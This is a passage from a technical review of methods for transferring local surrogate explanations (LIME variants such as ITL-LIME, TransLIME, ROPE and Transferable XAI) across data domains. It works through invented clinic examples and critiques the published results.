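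$$m_{i,j}=\frac{z_i^{\top}\tilde z_j}{\lVert z_i\rVert\,\lVert\tilde z_j\rVert},$$

and for a batch of $N$ records the training minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{c}=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}-\log\frac{\exp(m_{i,i}/\tau)}{\frac1N\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp(m_{i,j}/\tau)}.$$

The numerator grows as a record becomes more similar to its own copy. The denominator is an average over all the copies in the batch, so it shrinks as the record becomes less similar to the others. The temperature $\tau$ controls how sensitive the loss is to these differences, and both papers set it to 1.

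In a batch of three, if the medoid has a similarity of 0.8 to its own copy and of 0.1 and −0.2 to the other two copies, its term in the loss is about −0.48. If all three similarities were equal, the term would be zero, because the encoder's output would not distinguish the medoid's copy from the others. After training, ITL-LIME discards the head and keeps the encoder.

SCARF trains its encoder on corrupted records. It draws each replacement value separately, so the corrupted copies contain the same sort of impossible combinations that Raza and colleagues object to in LIME. However, these copies train only the encoder, not the surrogate. Bahri and colleagues also tried taking all the replacement values from a single other record, which keeps those values in realistic combinations with one another, but separate draws generally worked better.

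Raza and colleagues chose SCARF partly because it had outperformed denoising autoencoders, the kind of network that ALIME uses. Bahri and colleagues tested both on 69 tabular datasets. When every training record had a label, preparing a classifier with SCARF improved its accuracy by an average of 2.4%, against 1.6% for an autoencoder that learned to remove random noise. With labels for only a quarter of the training data, the gains were 3.7% and 1.7%. These averages leave out datasets on which the preparation made no clear difference. Part of the advantage came from the way SCARF corrupts records, since an autoencoder that used the same corruption improved accuracy by 2.2% with all the labels.

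Bahri and colleagues obtained these results after attaching a classifier to the encoder and retraining the whole network on labelled data, which could correct encodings that poorly reflected which records were alike. ITL-LIME uses the encoder's distances without this retraining. The loss also acts on the head's output, which ITL-LIME discards, so training does not directly set the distances it uses. The classification results are therefore only indirect evidence that patients with similar encodings are similar in ways that matter to the target model.

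The encoder has four layers of 256 units, with roughly 200,000 adjustable parameters. It is trained on the joined set of records, which differs for each patient, so the clinic has to train a new encoder for every explanation. LIME trains only the surrogate. Raza and colleagues leave the computational demands of their method to future work.

### Weights, outputs and the final fit

Once the encoder is ready, ITL-LIME passes the explained instance and all the joined records through it. If $d_i$ is the distance between the encoding of record $i$ and that of the explained instance, the record's kernel weight is

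$$\pi_i=\exp\!\left(-\frac{d_i^2}{2\sigma^2}\right).$$

The target model then labels every record. The last step is to fit a linear surrogate $g$ to those labels, as LIME does with its perturbed copies, optionally with a penalty on large coefficients.

For the invented patient, the six records might look like this, with $\sigma=1$:

| Record | Age | HbA1c (%) | Distance between encodings | Weight | Target model's output |
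|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainlander (the medoid) | 55 | 6.9 | 1.0 | 0.61 | 0.86 |
| Mainlander | 50 | 6.8 | 2.0 | 0.14 | 0.82 |
| Mainlander | 55 | 7.4 | 1.5 | 0.32 | 0.94 |
| Mainlander | 60 | 7.0 | 1.0 | 0.61 | 0.92 |
| Islander | 63 | 6.2 | 0.5 | 0.88 | 0.76 |
| Islander | 58 | 6.1 | 0.5 | 0.88 | 0.70 |

Without a penalty, the weighted fit gives approximately

$$g=0.78+0.07\times\frac{\text{age}-60}{10}+0.21\times(\text{HbA1c}-6.4).$$

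The doctor would take this to mean that, near this patient, an extra ten years of age adds about 7 percentage points to the predicted probability and an extra point of HbA1c adds about 21. For the patient's own values, the surrogate gives 0.78, close to the network's 0.80.

The four mainlanders carry about half of the total weight. All four have a higher HbA1c than the patient, partly because the label rule skipped the cluster around the 62-year-old, whose HbA1c was almost the same as the patient's. Both islanders have a lower HbA1c than the patient, so the slope for HbA1c comes largely from comparing mainlanders with islanders.

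The table doesn't include the mainlanders' own diagnoses, so the coefficients would be the same even if all of them were wrong, provided that ITL-LIME still chose the same medoid.

The value of $\sigma$ could matter a great deal. In the diabetes test by Shrestha and colleagues, narrowing the kernel reduced LIME's error far more than changing the sampling did. Raza and colleagues list the encoder's settings, including a batch size of 64, a learning rate of 0.001 and a dropout rate of 0.1 (dropout randomly switches off units during training), but the list doesn't include a value for $\sigma$.

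ITL-LIME is also partly random, even though it uses real records. K-medoids starts from random records, and SCARF corrupts random features. Unlike DLIME, ITL-LIME can therefore give different results on repeated runs unless the clinic fixes the random choices, though Raza and colleagues report the same top three features in every run.

### How many records does it borrow?

The small example met the 1:0.5 ratio easily, but the real datasets did not. Besides the diabetes records, Raza and colleagues used a survey of depression among Indian students. The source set had 11,440 students in western India, and the two target sets had 650 students in the east and 625 in the south.

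Fifteen clusters of Western students would average about 763 students each. A ratio of 1:1 would then require 763 target neighbours, more than either target set holds. A ratio of 1:0.75 would require 572, about nine tenths of either set, and even 1:0.5 would require 381, well over half. That many students can hardly be called one student's neighbours, so keeping the explanation local would depend almost entirely on the encoder's weights.

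For diabetes the mismatch is much worse. An average mainland cluster has about 6,449 records, while the Virgin Islands target set has 763 and the Guam set has 523. At a mainland-to-island ratio of 1:0.5, the method would need about 3,225 island records, more than four times as many as the larger set contains.

The paper does not explain clearly how ITL-LIME meets the ratio. It describes borrowing the whole cluster and setting the number of target neighbours from $\xi$, which is impossible with clusters of average size. Some clusters will be smaller, but for Guam even the 1:0.5 ratio needs a cluster of at most 1,046 records, less than a sixth of the average. The method may borrow only part of the cluster, although Raza and colleagues describe no step that selects records from within it. Their result at 1:1.5 for the eastern students fits this reading better, because borrowing the whole of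 an average cluster would require 1,144 target neighbours.

The number of mainlanders the method borrows affects what the surrogate describes. If it borrows a whole cluster of average size and adds every patient from Guam, mainlanders make up more than 92% of the records. If it keeps to the recommended ratios, they make up between half and two thirds. The choice of mainlanders then matters too, because the 500 nearest to the patient being explained would form a much tighter neighbourhood than 500 picked at random from the cluster.

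### What the two domains must share

Raza and colleagues assume that the source and target have the same features and the same possible labels, but different input distributions:

$$\mathcal{X}_S=\mathcal{X}_T,\qquad \mathcal{Y}_S=\mathcal{Y}_T,\qquad P_S(x)\neq P_T(x).$$

The two populations are expected to have different distributions, but the method does not need them to, since borrowing should be safer if they were identical. The features do have to match, and not only in name, because the target model takes the borrowed records as input. For example, some laboratories report HbA1c in millimoles per mole, where 6.4% becomes about 46, and the island's network would process that value as 46%, which is absurdly high.

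ITL-LIME doesn't assume that $P_S(y\mid x)=P_T(y\mid x)$, that is, that identical records carry the same risk in the source and target populations. A method that trained a predictor on mainland diagnoses would need this assumption. ITL-LIME largely avoids the problem because it uses those diagnoses only to choose the medoid. A clinic could remove that dependence by running the medoids through its own network and matching on the predictions, which would let it borrow from a source with no diagnoses. This would change the published method, and Raza and colleagues don't test it.

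The argument for borrowing also assumes that the source records are real. Raza and colleagues downloaded the diabetes data from Kaggle, where anyone can share a dataset, and describe it as electronic health records from US states and territories between 2015 and 2020. Baselight's catalogue entry, *Comprehensive Diabetes Clinical Dataset(100k Rows)*, lists columns such as smoking history, HbA1c and blood glucose, but not who collected the records or how. Such doubts are not unusual. In *Evidence of unreliable data and poor data provenance*, Gibson, White and colleagues identified two widely used Kaggle datasets without clear origins, one of them on diabetes, though it may be a different file. If the records are synthetic, they are no better a guide to which patients can exist than the process that generated them.

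Privacy rules, which Raza and colleagues give as one reason medical datasets are often small, could also stop a mainland agency from handing over its patients' records. ITL-LIME can't use averages or other summaries instead, because it has to run individual records through the island's network.

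## The case for transferring source explanations

A mainland agency that cannot release its patients' records may still be allowed to release explanations. It could train its own diabetes model, explain that model's predictions for a few typical patients, and send the island clinic only the coefficients. *TransLIME* (Raza, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes this kind of transfer for small tabular datasets. It uses clustering to find a few representative explanations in the source domain, called prototype explanations, and sends only these to the target domain, whereas Raza and colleagues' ITL-LIME borrowed patient records. Raza and colleagues report better explanations in tests on real datasets with little target data.

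Raza and colleagues give two reasons for transferring source explanations, one of which is that it exposes less of the source data. If the agency sent 15 prototype explanations, one for each cluster that ITL-LIME used, with ten coefficients each, the clinic would receive 150 numbers instead of thousands of records. The clinic would also need a way to tell which prototype its patient resembles. If that required seeing the record behind each prototype, the agency would have to release or disguise 15 real records. This would still greatly reduce the data exposed, and Raza and colleagues claim only a reduction.

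### Does a badly trained model need outside help?

Raza and colleagues' other reason is that a target model trained on few or poor-quality records may predict inaccurately for LIME's altered copies. The local decision boundary, where the predicted class changes, is then poorly defined, which they argue makes the explanation unreliable.

This seems to confuse errors in the target model with errors in its explanation. LIME's explanation is supposed to match the target model, so the model's output is the correct label for a perturbed copy of a record even when it is medically wrong. Suppose that few of the smokers in the clinic's 300 records happened to have diabetes, and the network learned to predict a lower risk for smokers. LIME would then give smoking a negative coefficient. That coefficient would be medically wrong but would accurately describe the network, and the doctor needs to see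 it because it is a reason to distrust the prediction. A mainland explanation with a positive coefficient for smoking would look more sensible but would hide the fault.

A network trained on few records may be erratic as well as wrong, giving very different outputs for similar patients. A linear surrogate then fits badly, and its coefficients depend on which perturbed copies of the patient's record LIME happened to draw. Outside information could stabilize the coefficients, but drawing more copies would do the same without a second model. If the surrogate still fits badly after that, the network is erratic near this patient, and the clinic would do better to tell the doctor so than to supply a tidier explanation from elsewhere.

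If the doctor is more interested in diabetes than in the network, the clinic can show an explanation of the mainland model separately, labelled as such. That model was trained on data from far more patients and may be a better guide to the disease.

### When the two models disagree

ITL-LIME uses the target model to label every record borrowed from the source domain. A borrowed explanation lacks this safeguard because its coefficients describe the source model, and concept shift can make them wrong for the target model.

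An invented example with two linear models shows the difference. Let $h$ be a patient's HbA1c in percentage points above 6%, and let $v$ be the weight lost over the past year, in units of 5 kg. The mainland model $f_S$ and the island model $f_T$ are

$$f_S=0.40+0.20\,h-0.10\,v,\qquad f_T=0.40+0.20\,h+0.10\,v.$$

On the mainland, most people who lost weight did so intentionally, and they have a lower risk. On the island, diabetes goes undiagnosed for longer, and much of the weight loss is a symptom of it. Neither dataset records whether the patient was trying to lose weight.

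Now suppose the clinic borrows four mainlanders, one for each combination of $h=0$ or $1$ and $v=0$ or $1$. The island's model gives them probabilities of 0.40, 0.60, 0.50 and 0.70. A linear fit to these outputs recovers the slopes of 0.20 and 0.10 exactly, whatever positive kernel weights the records have. (A curved target model would raise a separate problem.)

If the clinic borrows the mainland explanation instead, the doctor sees a coefficient of −0.10 for weight loss and takes the weight loss as reassuring, although it raises the island model's prediction. For a patient with an HbA1c of 7% who has lost 5 kg, the borrowed explanation gives 0.50 and the island model gives 0.70. Over the four records, the borrowed explanation has a mean squared error of 0.02, while the surrogate fitted to the island model's own outputs has an error of zero, so this is negative transfer under the adapted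 definition. Averaging the two explanations would reduce the error to 0.005, but it would also give weight loss a coefficient of zero, leaving out one of the two features the model uses.

Covariate shift does not contribute to this harm, because the borrowed explanation would be just as wrong if the two populations had identical distributions of HbA1c and weight loss.

Even without concept shift, when identical patients carry identical risks in both places, the borrowed explanation may not be safe to use. Its accuracy depends on whether the two models agree near the patient, and they may disagree because one of them learned the risks badly. This weakens the argument from poor training data. If the island's network is as unreliable as that argument requires, it probably differs from a well-trained mainland model, and the mainland explanation probably doesn't describe it.

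Concept shift also seems to be common in tabular data. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024) attributes this to missing variables and hidden confounders, as with the missing column on intended weight loss, whereas in image datasets a picture of a dog tends to get the same label everywhere. Lyu, Turcan and Wilder (2025), in *Explaining Concept Shift with Interpretable Feature Attribution*, cite earlier work that found concept shift to be the main cause of lost accuracy across a wide range of real distribution shifts. In their own medical data, respiratory failure was less strongly associated with COVID-19 hospitalisation after the Omicron variant arrived. Explanations of a model trained before Omicron would probably overstate the importance of respiratory failure in a model trained afterwards.

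### Blending a borrowed explanation with the model's own outputs

The clinic need not accept the mainland explanation as it stands. It could treat it as a first guess and let the island network's outputs revise it. An older method, which Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *BayLIME*, designed for a different purpose, shows how this could work. BayLIME starts from a prior estimate of the coefficients and combines it with LIME's estimate from the altered copies. With one standardised feature and equal kernel weights, the result is approximately

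$$\hat\beta=\rho\,\mu_0+(1-\rho)\,\beta_{\text{LIME}},\qquad \rho=\frac{\lambda}{\lambda+N},\qquad N=\alpha w_c n.$$

Here $\mu_0$ is the prior coefficient and $\beta_{\text{LIME}}$ is the coefficient that best fits the $n$ copies. Each copy has kernel weight $w_c$, and $\alpha$ is larger when the outputs lie closer to a straight line. The product $N$ is the effective number of copies, $\lambda$ is the number of data points the prior counts for, and $\rho$ is the prior's share of the result.

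Zhao and colleagues suggest taking the prior from explanations of similar instances, from other explanation methods or from tests of the model. Using a different model's explanation goes beyond these suggestions. In the weight-loss example, $\mu_0$ would be −0.10 and $\beta_{\text{LIME}}$ would be 0.10. If the prior counts for 300 points and there are effectively 100 copies, the blended coefficient is −0.05, which still has the wrong sign. With effectively 5,000 copies, it is about 0.09. Because the two coefficients are equal and opposite, the sign is wrong whenever the prior outweighs the copies.

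The borrowed explanation has the most influence when the clinic has few outputs from its own model, as can happen with a large network. Zhao and colleagues found that the image classifier Inception V3 could label only about 100 copies in 20 seconds. A small network for clinic records can label thousands of copies very quickly, so the borrowed explanation then has little effect, whether it is right or wrong.

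Blending also makes stability a poor test of a borrowed explanation. Zhao and colleagues point out that the prior doesn't depend on the random copies, so giving it more weight makes repeated runs agree more closely, even if the prior is wrong. TransLIME's reported gains are in local fidelity and stability, but only a gain in fidelity could show that the source explanations described the target model.

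### Correcting it feature by feature

A weighted average pulls every coefficient towards the source. If the two models differ on only one or two features, it makes more sense to keep the rest of the source explanation and correct those. Lyu and colleagues do something similar for predictors. Their method, SGShift, takes a model $h_S$ trained on the source and looks for a small set of corrections $\delta$ that makes it fit the target:

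$$\min_{\delta}\;\frac{1}{n_T}\sum_{i=1}^{n_T}\ell\bigl(h_S(x_i)+\phi(x_i)^{\top}\delta,\;y_i\bigr)+\lambda\lVert\delta\rVert_1.$$

The sum runs over $n_T$ target records with outcomes $y_i$, and $\ell$ is the loss. By default, $\phi(x_i)$ is the vector of standardised features. The last term sums the absolute values of the corrections and pushes most of them to exactly zero, so the nonzero ones show which features changed. In the weight-loss example, the full correction is 0 for HbA1c and 0.20 for weight loss, in that example's units.

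Lyu and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the squared error in the corrections is at most on the order of $a\log K/n_T$, where $a$ is the number of corrections needed and $K$ is the number considered. If few features have changed, a small target dataset can be enough to estimate the corrections, however complicated the source model is.

That is an advantage when each $y_i$ is a diagnosis. To correct an explanation, however, the clinic would replace the diagnoses with its network's outputs, which are not scarce. Lyu and colleagues don't consider this use. If the clinic has enough outputs to find the corrections, it can usually fit the whole surrogate directly. The source explanation would still save some queries, and perhaps some realistic inputs if the clinic refuses to use artificial ones.

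In computer vision, *Transferring Visual Explainability from Self-Explaining to Prediction-Only Vision Transformers via Task Arithmetic* (2025) describes how to transfer the ability to explain rather than the explanations themselves. The method adds a change in parameters, learned from a self-explaining source model, to a target model that only predicts. This requires access to both models' parameters and a shared starting network, and the clinic can't be sure of having either.

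### Showing people how two explanations differ

A source explanation may help a person more than it helps a surrogate model. A doctor who already understands the mainland (source) model could learn the island (target) model faster by being told only how it differs.

Bo, Hao and Lim (2024) tried this within a single model in *Incremental XAI*. They trained a random forest to predict house prices in King County, Washington, and split the houses at 2,500 square feet of living area. For the smaller houses, the explanation gave a list of coefficients, such as $95,000 for each extra thousand square feet. For the larger ones, it gave changes to those coefficients, such as a further $120,000. A penalty on the changes kept most of them near zero, so people had less to remember.

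The penalty reduced fidelity somewhat. On average, the incremental explanation missed the forest's predictions by $53,800, compared with $48,500 for two separately fitted explanations, $68,400 for a single explanation for all houses, and $32,400 for LIME. In a study with 160 people, those who learned from the incremental explanation predicted the forest's output about as well as those who learned from two separate ones, and they did it faster.

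Wang, Zhang and Lim (2026), in *Transferable XAI*, extend this to other kinds of difference. They write the second explanation as a transformation of the first,

$$w_T=A\,w_O+b,$$

where $w_O$ holds the coefficients that the user learns first (O for "original") and $w_T$ those of the second domain. They use "domain" broadly, to cover a group of inputs, a prediction task or a set of attributes, and the form of $A$ and $b$ depends on which of these changes:

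| What changes | Second explanation | What the penalty favours |
|---|---|---|
| Group of inputs (subspace) | $w_T=w_O+w_\Delta$ | Changes of zero |
| Prediction task | $w_T=\mathrm{diag}(\kappa)\,w_O$ | Scales of one |
| Set of attributes | $w_T=M^{\top}w_O$ | Shared attributes left alone, few other links |

The subspace form, Incremental XAI, could express the difference between the island and mainland models by adding 0.20 to the coefficient for weight loss. The task form would multiply that coefficient by −1. In Wang and colleagues' example of the task form, the user moves from diabetes to heart disease. BMI keeps roughly the same influence, age counts 1.6 times as much, and the coefficient for blood sugar changes sign and shrinks by a factor of 5.1.

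For attributes, they first subtract each attribute's average, which removes the intercept. They then assume that the first set can be written as a linear function of the second, $\chi_O=M\chi_T$, where $\chi$ denotes the values after subtraction. The two explanations should give the same prediction, so

$$w_T^{\top}\chi_T=w_O^{\top}\chi_O=w_O^{\top}M\chi_T,$$

and therefore $w_T=M^{\top}w_O$. A change of units is the simplest case. One percentage point of HbA1c equals about 10.9 millimoles per mole, so a coefficient of 0.20 per point becomes about 0.018 per millimole per mole. BMI is harder, because it is not a linear function of height and weight, and the mapping can only approximate it.

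Wang and colleagues fit both explanations together by minimising

$$\mathrm{MSE}(g_O,f_O)+\mathrm{MSE}(g_T,f_T)+\lambda\,P(A,b).$$

The first two terms are the mean squared errors between the outputs of each explanation ($g_O$ or $g_T$) and those of the model it explains ($f_O$ or $f_T$). $P$ is the penalty in the table, and $\lambda$ sets its strength. This method is much safer than borrowing an explanation unchanged, because $g_T$ has to match the outputs of $f_T$, so a coefficient with the wrong sign raises the loss.

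### Did it help people?

Wang and colleagues ran two experiments, one on tasks and one on attributes, using health records from a US national survey and air-quality measurements from Beijing. They left out subspaces because Bo and colleagues had already studied them.

The task experiment had 400 participants. Some worked with the risks of diabetes and heart disease, and the others with two sizes of airborne particle. For the second task, each participant was assigned one of four conditions: no explanation, the first task's explanation, a separate explanation of the second task, or the first explanation with the scales added. In each of 20 trials, participants estimated the outputs of the explanation and the model from the input values alone. They then saw their assigned explanation, if any, estimated the model's output again, and saw the answers.

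Participants who saw the scales gave estimates that agreed more closely with the correct task's explanation, and they judged more accurately how much each factor's influence changed between tasks. They rated the relation between the tasks as clearer only for air pollution. Ratings of ease of use did not differ significantly.

The attributes experiment, with 222 participants, produced weaker results. In the health version, one model used BMI and high blood pressure, and the other used height and weight instead. People who saw the mapping better understood how the two sets of attributes corresponded. But they were no better than people given a separate explanation at estimating the second explanation's output or recalling its coefficients. Of the 11 students who tried the mapping in a preliminary study, six found it clear, and one who struggled complained of "too many numbers".

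In the preliminary studies, students who had no explanation for the second domain tended to reuse the coefficients from the first, the same mistake a clinic makes when it borrows a mainland explanation despite concept shift. Showing people the differences is a sensible remedy, at least for those who are comfortable with arithmetic and willing to make an effort. Wang and colleagues paid bonuses for accurate answers and acknowledge that the method may work less well in ordinary use.

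### What linking does to fidelity

Linking the explanations did not make them more faithful. Wang and colleagues measured fidelity by $R^2$, the share of the variation in a model's outputs that the explanation reproduces. It was 0.72 for diabetes and 0.74 for heart disease, whether they fitted the explanations separately or together. For both particle sizes, it was 0.89 when fitted separately and 0.88 when fitted together. In eight such comparisons, the linked explanation scored the same four times and 0.01 lower four times, a negligible loss. But the health dataset had 3,310 records, so the results don't show what would happen with a few hundred.

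A strong penalty could do more damage. Take the two coefficients for weight loss, −0.10 on the mainland and 0.10 on the island, and suppose that weight loss is standardised and uncorrelated with HbA1c in both places. Under the subspace form, the part of the loss that involves them is

$$(u+0.10)^2+(t-0.10)^2+\lambda\,|t-u|,$$

where $u$ and $t$ are the fitted mainland and island coefficients. With $\lambda=0.1$, the best values are −0.05 and 0.05. With $\lambda=0.2$ or more, both are zero, and neither explanation shows that weight loss matters. Each model's explanation has become worse because of the other model.

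Wang and colleagues also warn that if one model has learned a spurious relation from bad data, fitting the two explanations together can spread it to the other model's explanation. A clinic could protect the mainland explanation by holding it fixed and fitting only the changes from it. To protect its own explanation, the clinic would also need to fit a separate explanation of the island's network and check that the linked one is about as faithful.

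## The case for explanations that hold under many shifts

Every fidelity score depends on the inputs used to compute it. A surrogate may match the island's network on today's patients but stop matching it when the patients change. In *Robust and Stable Black Box Explanations*, Lakkaraju, Arsov and Bastani (2020) therefore consider fidelity on a single distribution too weak a goal. They want explanations that hold over a set of possible shifts, and their method needs no source data.

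They begin with two perfectly correlated features, $x_1$ and $x_2$. The target model predicts the positive class when $x_2\geq 0$, while the explanation's rule is $x_1\geq 0$. The two rules agree on every input, so the explanation has perfect fidelity even though it uses a feature the model ignores. If the features become independent, and each is positive half the time, the rules agree on only half the inputs.

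In this example the true outcome depends on $x_1$. The model has learned the wrong feature and will fail when the correlation breaks, but the explanation does not show this. Lakkaraju and colleagues care about such cases because people use explanations to judge whether a model would work elsewhere, such as in another hospital.

The example is a weaker objection to LIME than to methods that fit surrogates to real records. As with BMI and waist circumference earlier, LIME draws each feature separately, which breaks the correlation, while real island records keep it. Mainland records would help only if one measurement sometimes varies without the other there.

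### The worst case over a set of shifts

Lakkaraju and colleagues call their method ROPE (Robust Post hoc Explanations). Let $p$ be the distribution of inputs, $f$ the target model and $g$ the surrogate. Moving every input by the same vector $\delta$ gives the shifted distribution $p_\delta(x)=p(x-\delta)$. For a set $\Delta$ of possible shifts, the aim is to find

$$\min_{g}\;\max_{\delta\in\Delta}\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_\delta}\bigl[\ell(g(x),f(x))\bigr],$$

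the surrogate whose average loss is smallest under the worst shift. This can be intractable, so ROPE minimises an upper bound that moves the maximum inside the expectation:

$$\max_{\delta\in\Delta}\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_\delta}\bigl[\ell(g(x),f(x))\bigr]\;\leq\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}\Bigl[\max_{\delta\in\Delta}\ell\bigl(g(x+\delta),f(x+\delta)\bigr)\Bigr].$$

The proof uses the fact that drawing an input from $p_\delta$ is the same as drawing $x$ from $p$ and adding $\delta$. For any allowed $\delta$, the loss at $x+\delta$ is at most the largest loss over all allowed shifts of $x$. Averaging over $x$ preserves this inequality, so it holds for every allowed $\delta$, including the worst one.

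The bound can be much larger than the quantity it replaces. Suppose BMI and waist circumference follow the same standard bell curve and are perfectly correlated. The network flags patients with above-average BMI, and the explanation is "above-average waist". If every waist grows by half a standard deviation while BMI stays the same, the explanation is wrong for 19% of patients. No other shift of that size in a single feature causes more errors. The bound, however, is 38%, because it allows each patient to shift in whichever direction causes a mistake, so waists just below average grow and those just above it shrink. ROPE therefore also guards against changes in correlation, which don't occur when everyone shifts by the same amount.

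For $\Delta$, Lakkaraju and colleagues want shifts in which at most $s_0$ features change, each by at most $\delta_{\max}$, since people usually ask what happens when a few things change. That set isn't convex, so they limit the total change instead of the number of features:

$$\Delta=\Bigl\{\delta:\textstyle\sum_j|\delta_j|\leq s_0,\;\;|\delta_j|\leq\delta_{\max}\text{ for every } j\Bigr\}.$$

When $\delta_{\max}$ is at most 1, this contains all the sparse shifts, along with some that change more features.

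A small worst-case error also means that the surrogate approximates, on average, the effect of changing a single feature. If the average worst-case absolute error is at most $\epsilon$, the surrogate's average absolute error is at most $\epsilon$ both before and after an allowed change in one feature. The change in the surrogate's output therefore differs from the change in the model's output by at most $2\epsilon$ on average. Ordinary fidelity does not guarantee this, as the example of $x_1$ and $x_2$ shows.

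To fit a linear surrogate, ROPE uses adversarial training. At each step it takes a record $x$ and looks for the shift that would raise the loss most, treating the loss as a straight line near $x$:

$$\delta^*=\arg\max_{\delta\in\Delta}\;\nabla_x\,\ell\bigl(g(x),f(x)\bigr)^{\top}\delta.$$

This is a linear program. With a gradient of $(0.4,-0.9,0.1)$, $s_0=1$ and $\delta_{\max}=0.5$, the solution is $\delta^*=(0.5,-0.5,0)$. ROPE then adjusts the surrogate's coefficients to reduce the loss at $x+\delta^*$. The gradient depends on the slopes of both the target model and the surrogate. This is awkward for a random forest, whose slope is zero almost everywhere. Lakkaraju and colleagues also apply ROPE to random forests, but don't say how they handle this.

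### Tests on courts, schools and hospitals

Lakkaraju and colleagues aim for a global explanation, which covers the model's behaviour on the whole population, but their objective doesn't require one. A clinic could let $p$ be the weighted neighbourhood of one patient and fit a surrogate that holds under small shifts of $p$. Lakkaraju and colleagues don't test this use. The closest version of their method divides the data into clusters and fits a separate robust model to each.

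They tested ROPE on records of 31,000 defendants released on bail in two states, 19,000 students in two school districts, and 22,000 patients, some diagnosed with diabetes, in two California counties. For each dataset, they built the explanations on data from one location and checked them on data from the other. Fidelity was the share of people for whom the explanation and a five-layer neural network predicted the same class. The comparison included SHAP, which also fits linear models to individual predictions, and MUSE, which summarises a whole model in rules. Each table cell shows fidelity at the first location, then at the second.

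| Explanation | Bail | Graduation | Diabetes |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.79 → 0.64 | 0.68 → 0.57 | 0.81 → 0.69 |
| SHAP | 0.76 → 0.66 | 0.67 → 0.59 | 0.83 → 0.68 |
| MUSE | 0.75 → 0.59 | 0.66 → 0.51 | 0.79 → 0.61 |
| ROPE, one logistic regression | 0.61 → 0.59 | 0.57 → 0.57 | 0.70 → 0.68 |
| ROPE, one logistic regression per cluster | 0.79 → 0.74 | 0.70 → 0.69 | 0.82 → 0.76 |
| ROPE, one rule set per cluster | 0.82 → 0.77 | 0.73 → 0.71 | 0.84 → 0.78 |

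The small percentage drop in fidelity that Lakkaraju and colleagues emphasise isn't much use if fidelity was low to begin with. The single logistic regression lost only 3% on the bail data, yet it still matched the network less often than LIME did in the second state. The clustered versions are more impressive because they matched the network at least as often as LIME in the first state and clearly more often in the second.

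It is unclear how much of this gain came from the worst-case training. Some of it could come from the clusters, because the table has no clustered logistic regression trained in the ordinary way. LIME was also at a disadvantage. Lakkaraju and colleagues turned it into a global explanation by keeping a few representative local surrogates and applying the nearest one to each patient. LIME normally fits a new surrogate for every patient, including those from the second county.

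Another of their tests is closer to borrowing data from a different domain. They trained a logistic regression on one state's bail data and explained it using the other state's. Since the model was linear, they could compare its coefficients directly with those of each explanation. The distance was 4.37 for LIME, 4.28 for SHAP and 2.69 for ROPE. They don't report the distances for explanations built on the first state's data, so we can't tell whether using the other state's data made the explanations worse.

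### How explanations change under real shifts

Li, Qiao and colleagues (2023), in *Are Data-driven Explanations Robust against Out-of-distribution Data?*, studied image classifiers trained on animal photographs from camera traps. The explanations highlight the pixels that matter most. To score each explanation, they restored those pixels to a blurred picture and measured how quickly the model's confidence returned. The average score was 0.778 for familiar locations and 0.584 for new ones.

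In a second test, on predicting urban land, the score fell from 0.535 to −0.113. But this score compares the explanation with models that experts had verified, not with the model being explained. An accurate explanation could therefore score low if the model makes its predictions about an unfamiliar continent for bad reasons.

Their remedy, DRE (Distributionally Robust Explanations), retrains the model. It takes two training examples, $x$ and $x'$, with the same label but from different groups, blends them in proportion $\tau$, and penalises the difference between

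$$e\bigl(\tau x+(1-\tau)x'\bigr)\quad\text{and}\quad\tau\,e(x)+(1-\tau)\,e(x'),$$

where $e$ gives the importance scores. A second penalty keeps the scores sparse, since spreading importance evenly over all features would satisfy the first. On photographs from new locations, DRE raised accuracy from 46.1% to 53.0% and explanation fidelity from 0.584 to 0.644.

Consistency doesn't guarantee fidelity. On another image dataset, a version of DRE with only the sparsity penalty gave more consistent explanations than full DRE, but their fidelity was lower than after ordinary training. The clinic would also have to replace its network to use DRE, and an explanation of the new network wouldn't explain the old one's predictions.

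Later work suggests that the damage varies a good deal. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, fitted a linear surrogate to a neural network that predicted California house prices, using only data from the middle 80% of incomes. The surrogate accounted for about 65% of the variation in the network's outputs within that range. Outside it, the surrogate accounted for about the same share in the top tenth of incomes, but only 29% in the bottom tenth.

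Ozechi (2026), in *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?*, examined payment data in which more than half the features shifted while the relation between features and fraud showed no detectable change. The target model was an isolation forest, which scores a transaction by how easily random splits separate it from the others. Ozechi replaced the five features that an explanation ranked highest with typical values and measured how much the score changed. The model stayed the same, but this effect fell by 9.1% over four periods. The explanations were new ones for new transactions, and importance had spread over more features, so the top five may have mattered less.

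Explanations from the original model had 72% to 77% of the effect of the updated models' own explanations. The gap was present in the first period and didn't widen, so the change of model probably caused more of it than accumulating covariate shift did. Ozechi recommends generating new explanations after every update. The result comes from one dataset and an explanation method that uses the forest's internal splits, so it may not apply to surrogates.

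### The cost of guarding against everything

Robustness costs nothing in the example of $x_1$ and $x_2$, because a simple rule can describe the model exactly. Most neural networks have no such description. Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, prove what this implies. Let

$$d(f,G)=\min_{g\in G}\max_{x}\;\ell\bigl(f(x),g(x)\bigr)$$

be the smallest worst-case loss that any surrogate in the family $G$ can achieve. For every explanation, however good it is in one neighbourhood, there is another neighbourhood in which its loss reaches at least $d(f,G)$. The proof finds the input where the explanation does worst and builds a neighbourhood that contains it. Han and colleagues conclude that looking for the best explanation without naming a neighbourhood is "futile".

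A doctor might lose useful information by relying on a more robust explanation. Suppose the network's output is $0.2+0.2u^2$, where $u$ measures sleep on a scale from −1 (very little) to 1 (a great deal), and the patient is at $u=0.5$. For inputs between 0.4 and 0.6, the best line has a slope of 0.2 and an error of at most 0.001. Over the whole range, the line with the smallest worst-case error is flat at 0.3, with an error of up to 0.1. The flat line is the more robust explanation, but the doctor would conclude from it that sleep makes no difference to the output.

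LINEX, introduced in *Locally Invariant Explanations* (Dhurandhar, Ahuja and colleagues, 2022), has a similar tendency by design. It resamples one neighbourhood to make several "environments" and fits a single linear explanation across them. For two environments with independent features, Dhurandhar and colleagues prove that if a feature's separately fitted coefficients have the same sign, its final coefficient is the one closer to zero, and otherwise it is zero. Slopes of 0.3 and 0.1 would give 0.1, while 0.3 and −0.1 would give zero.

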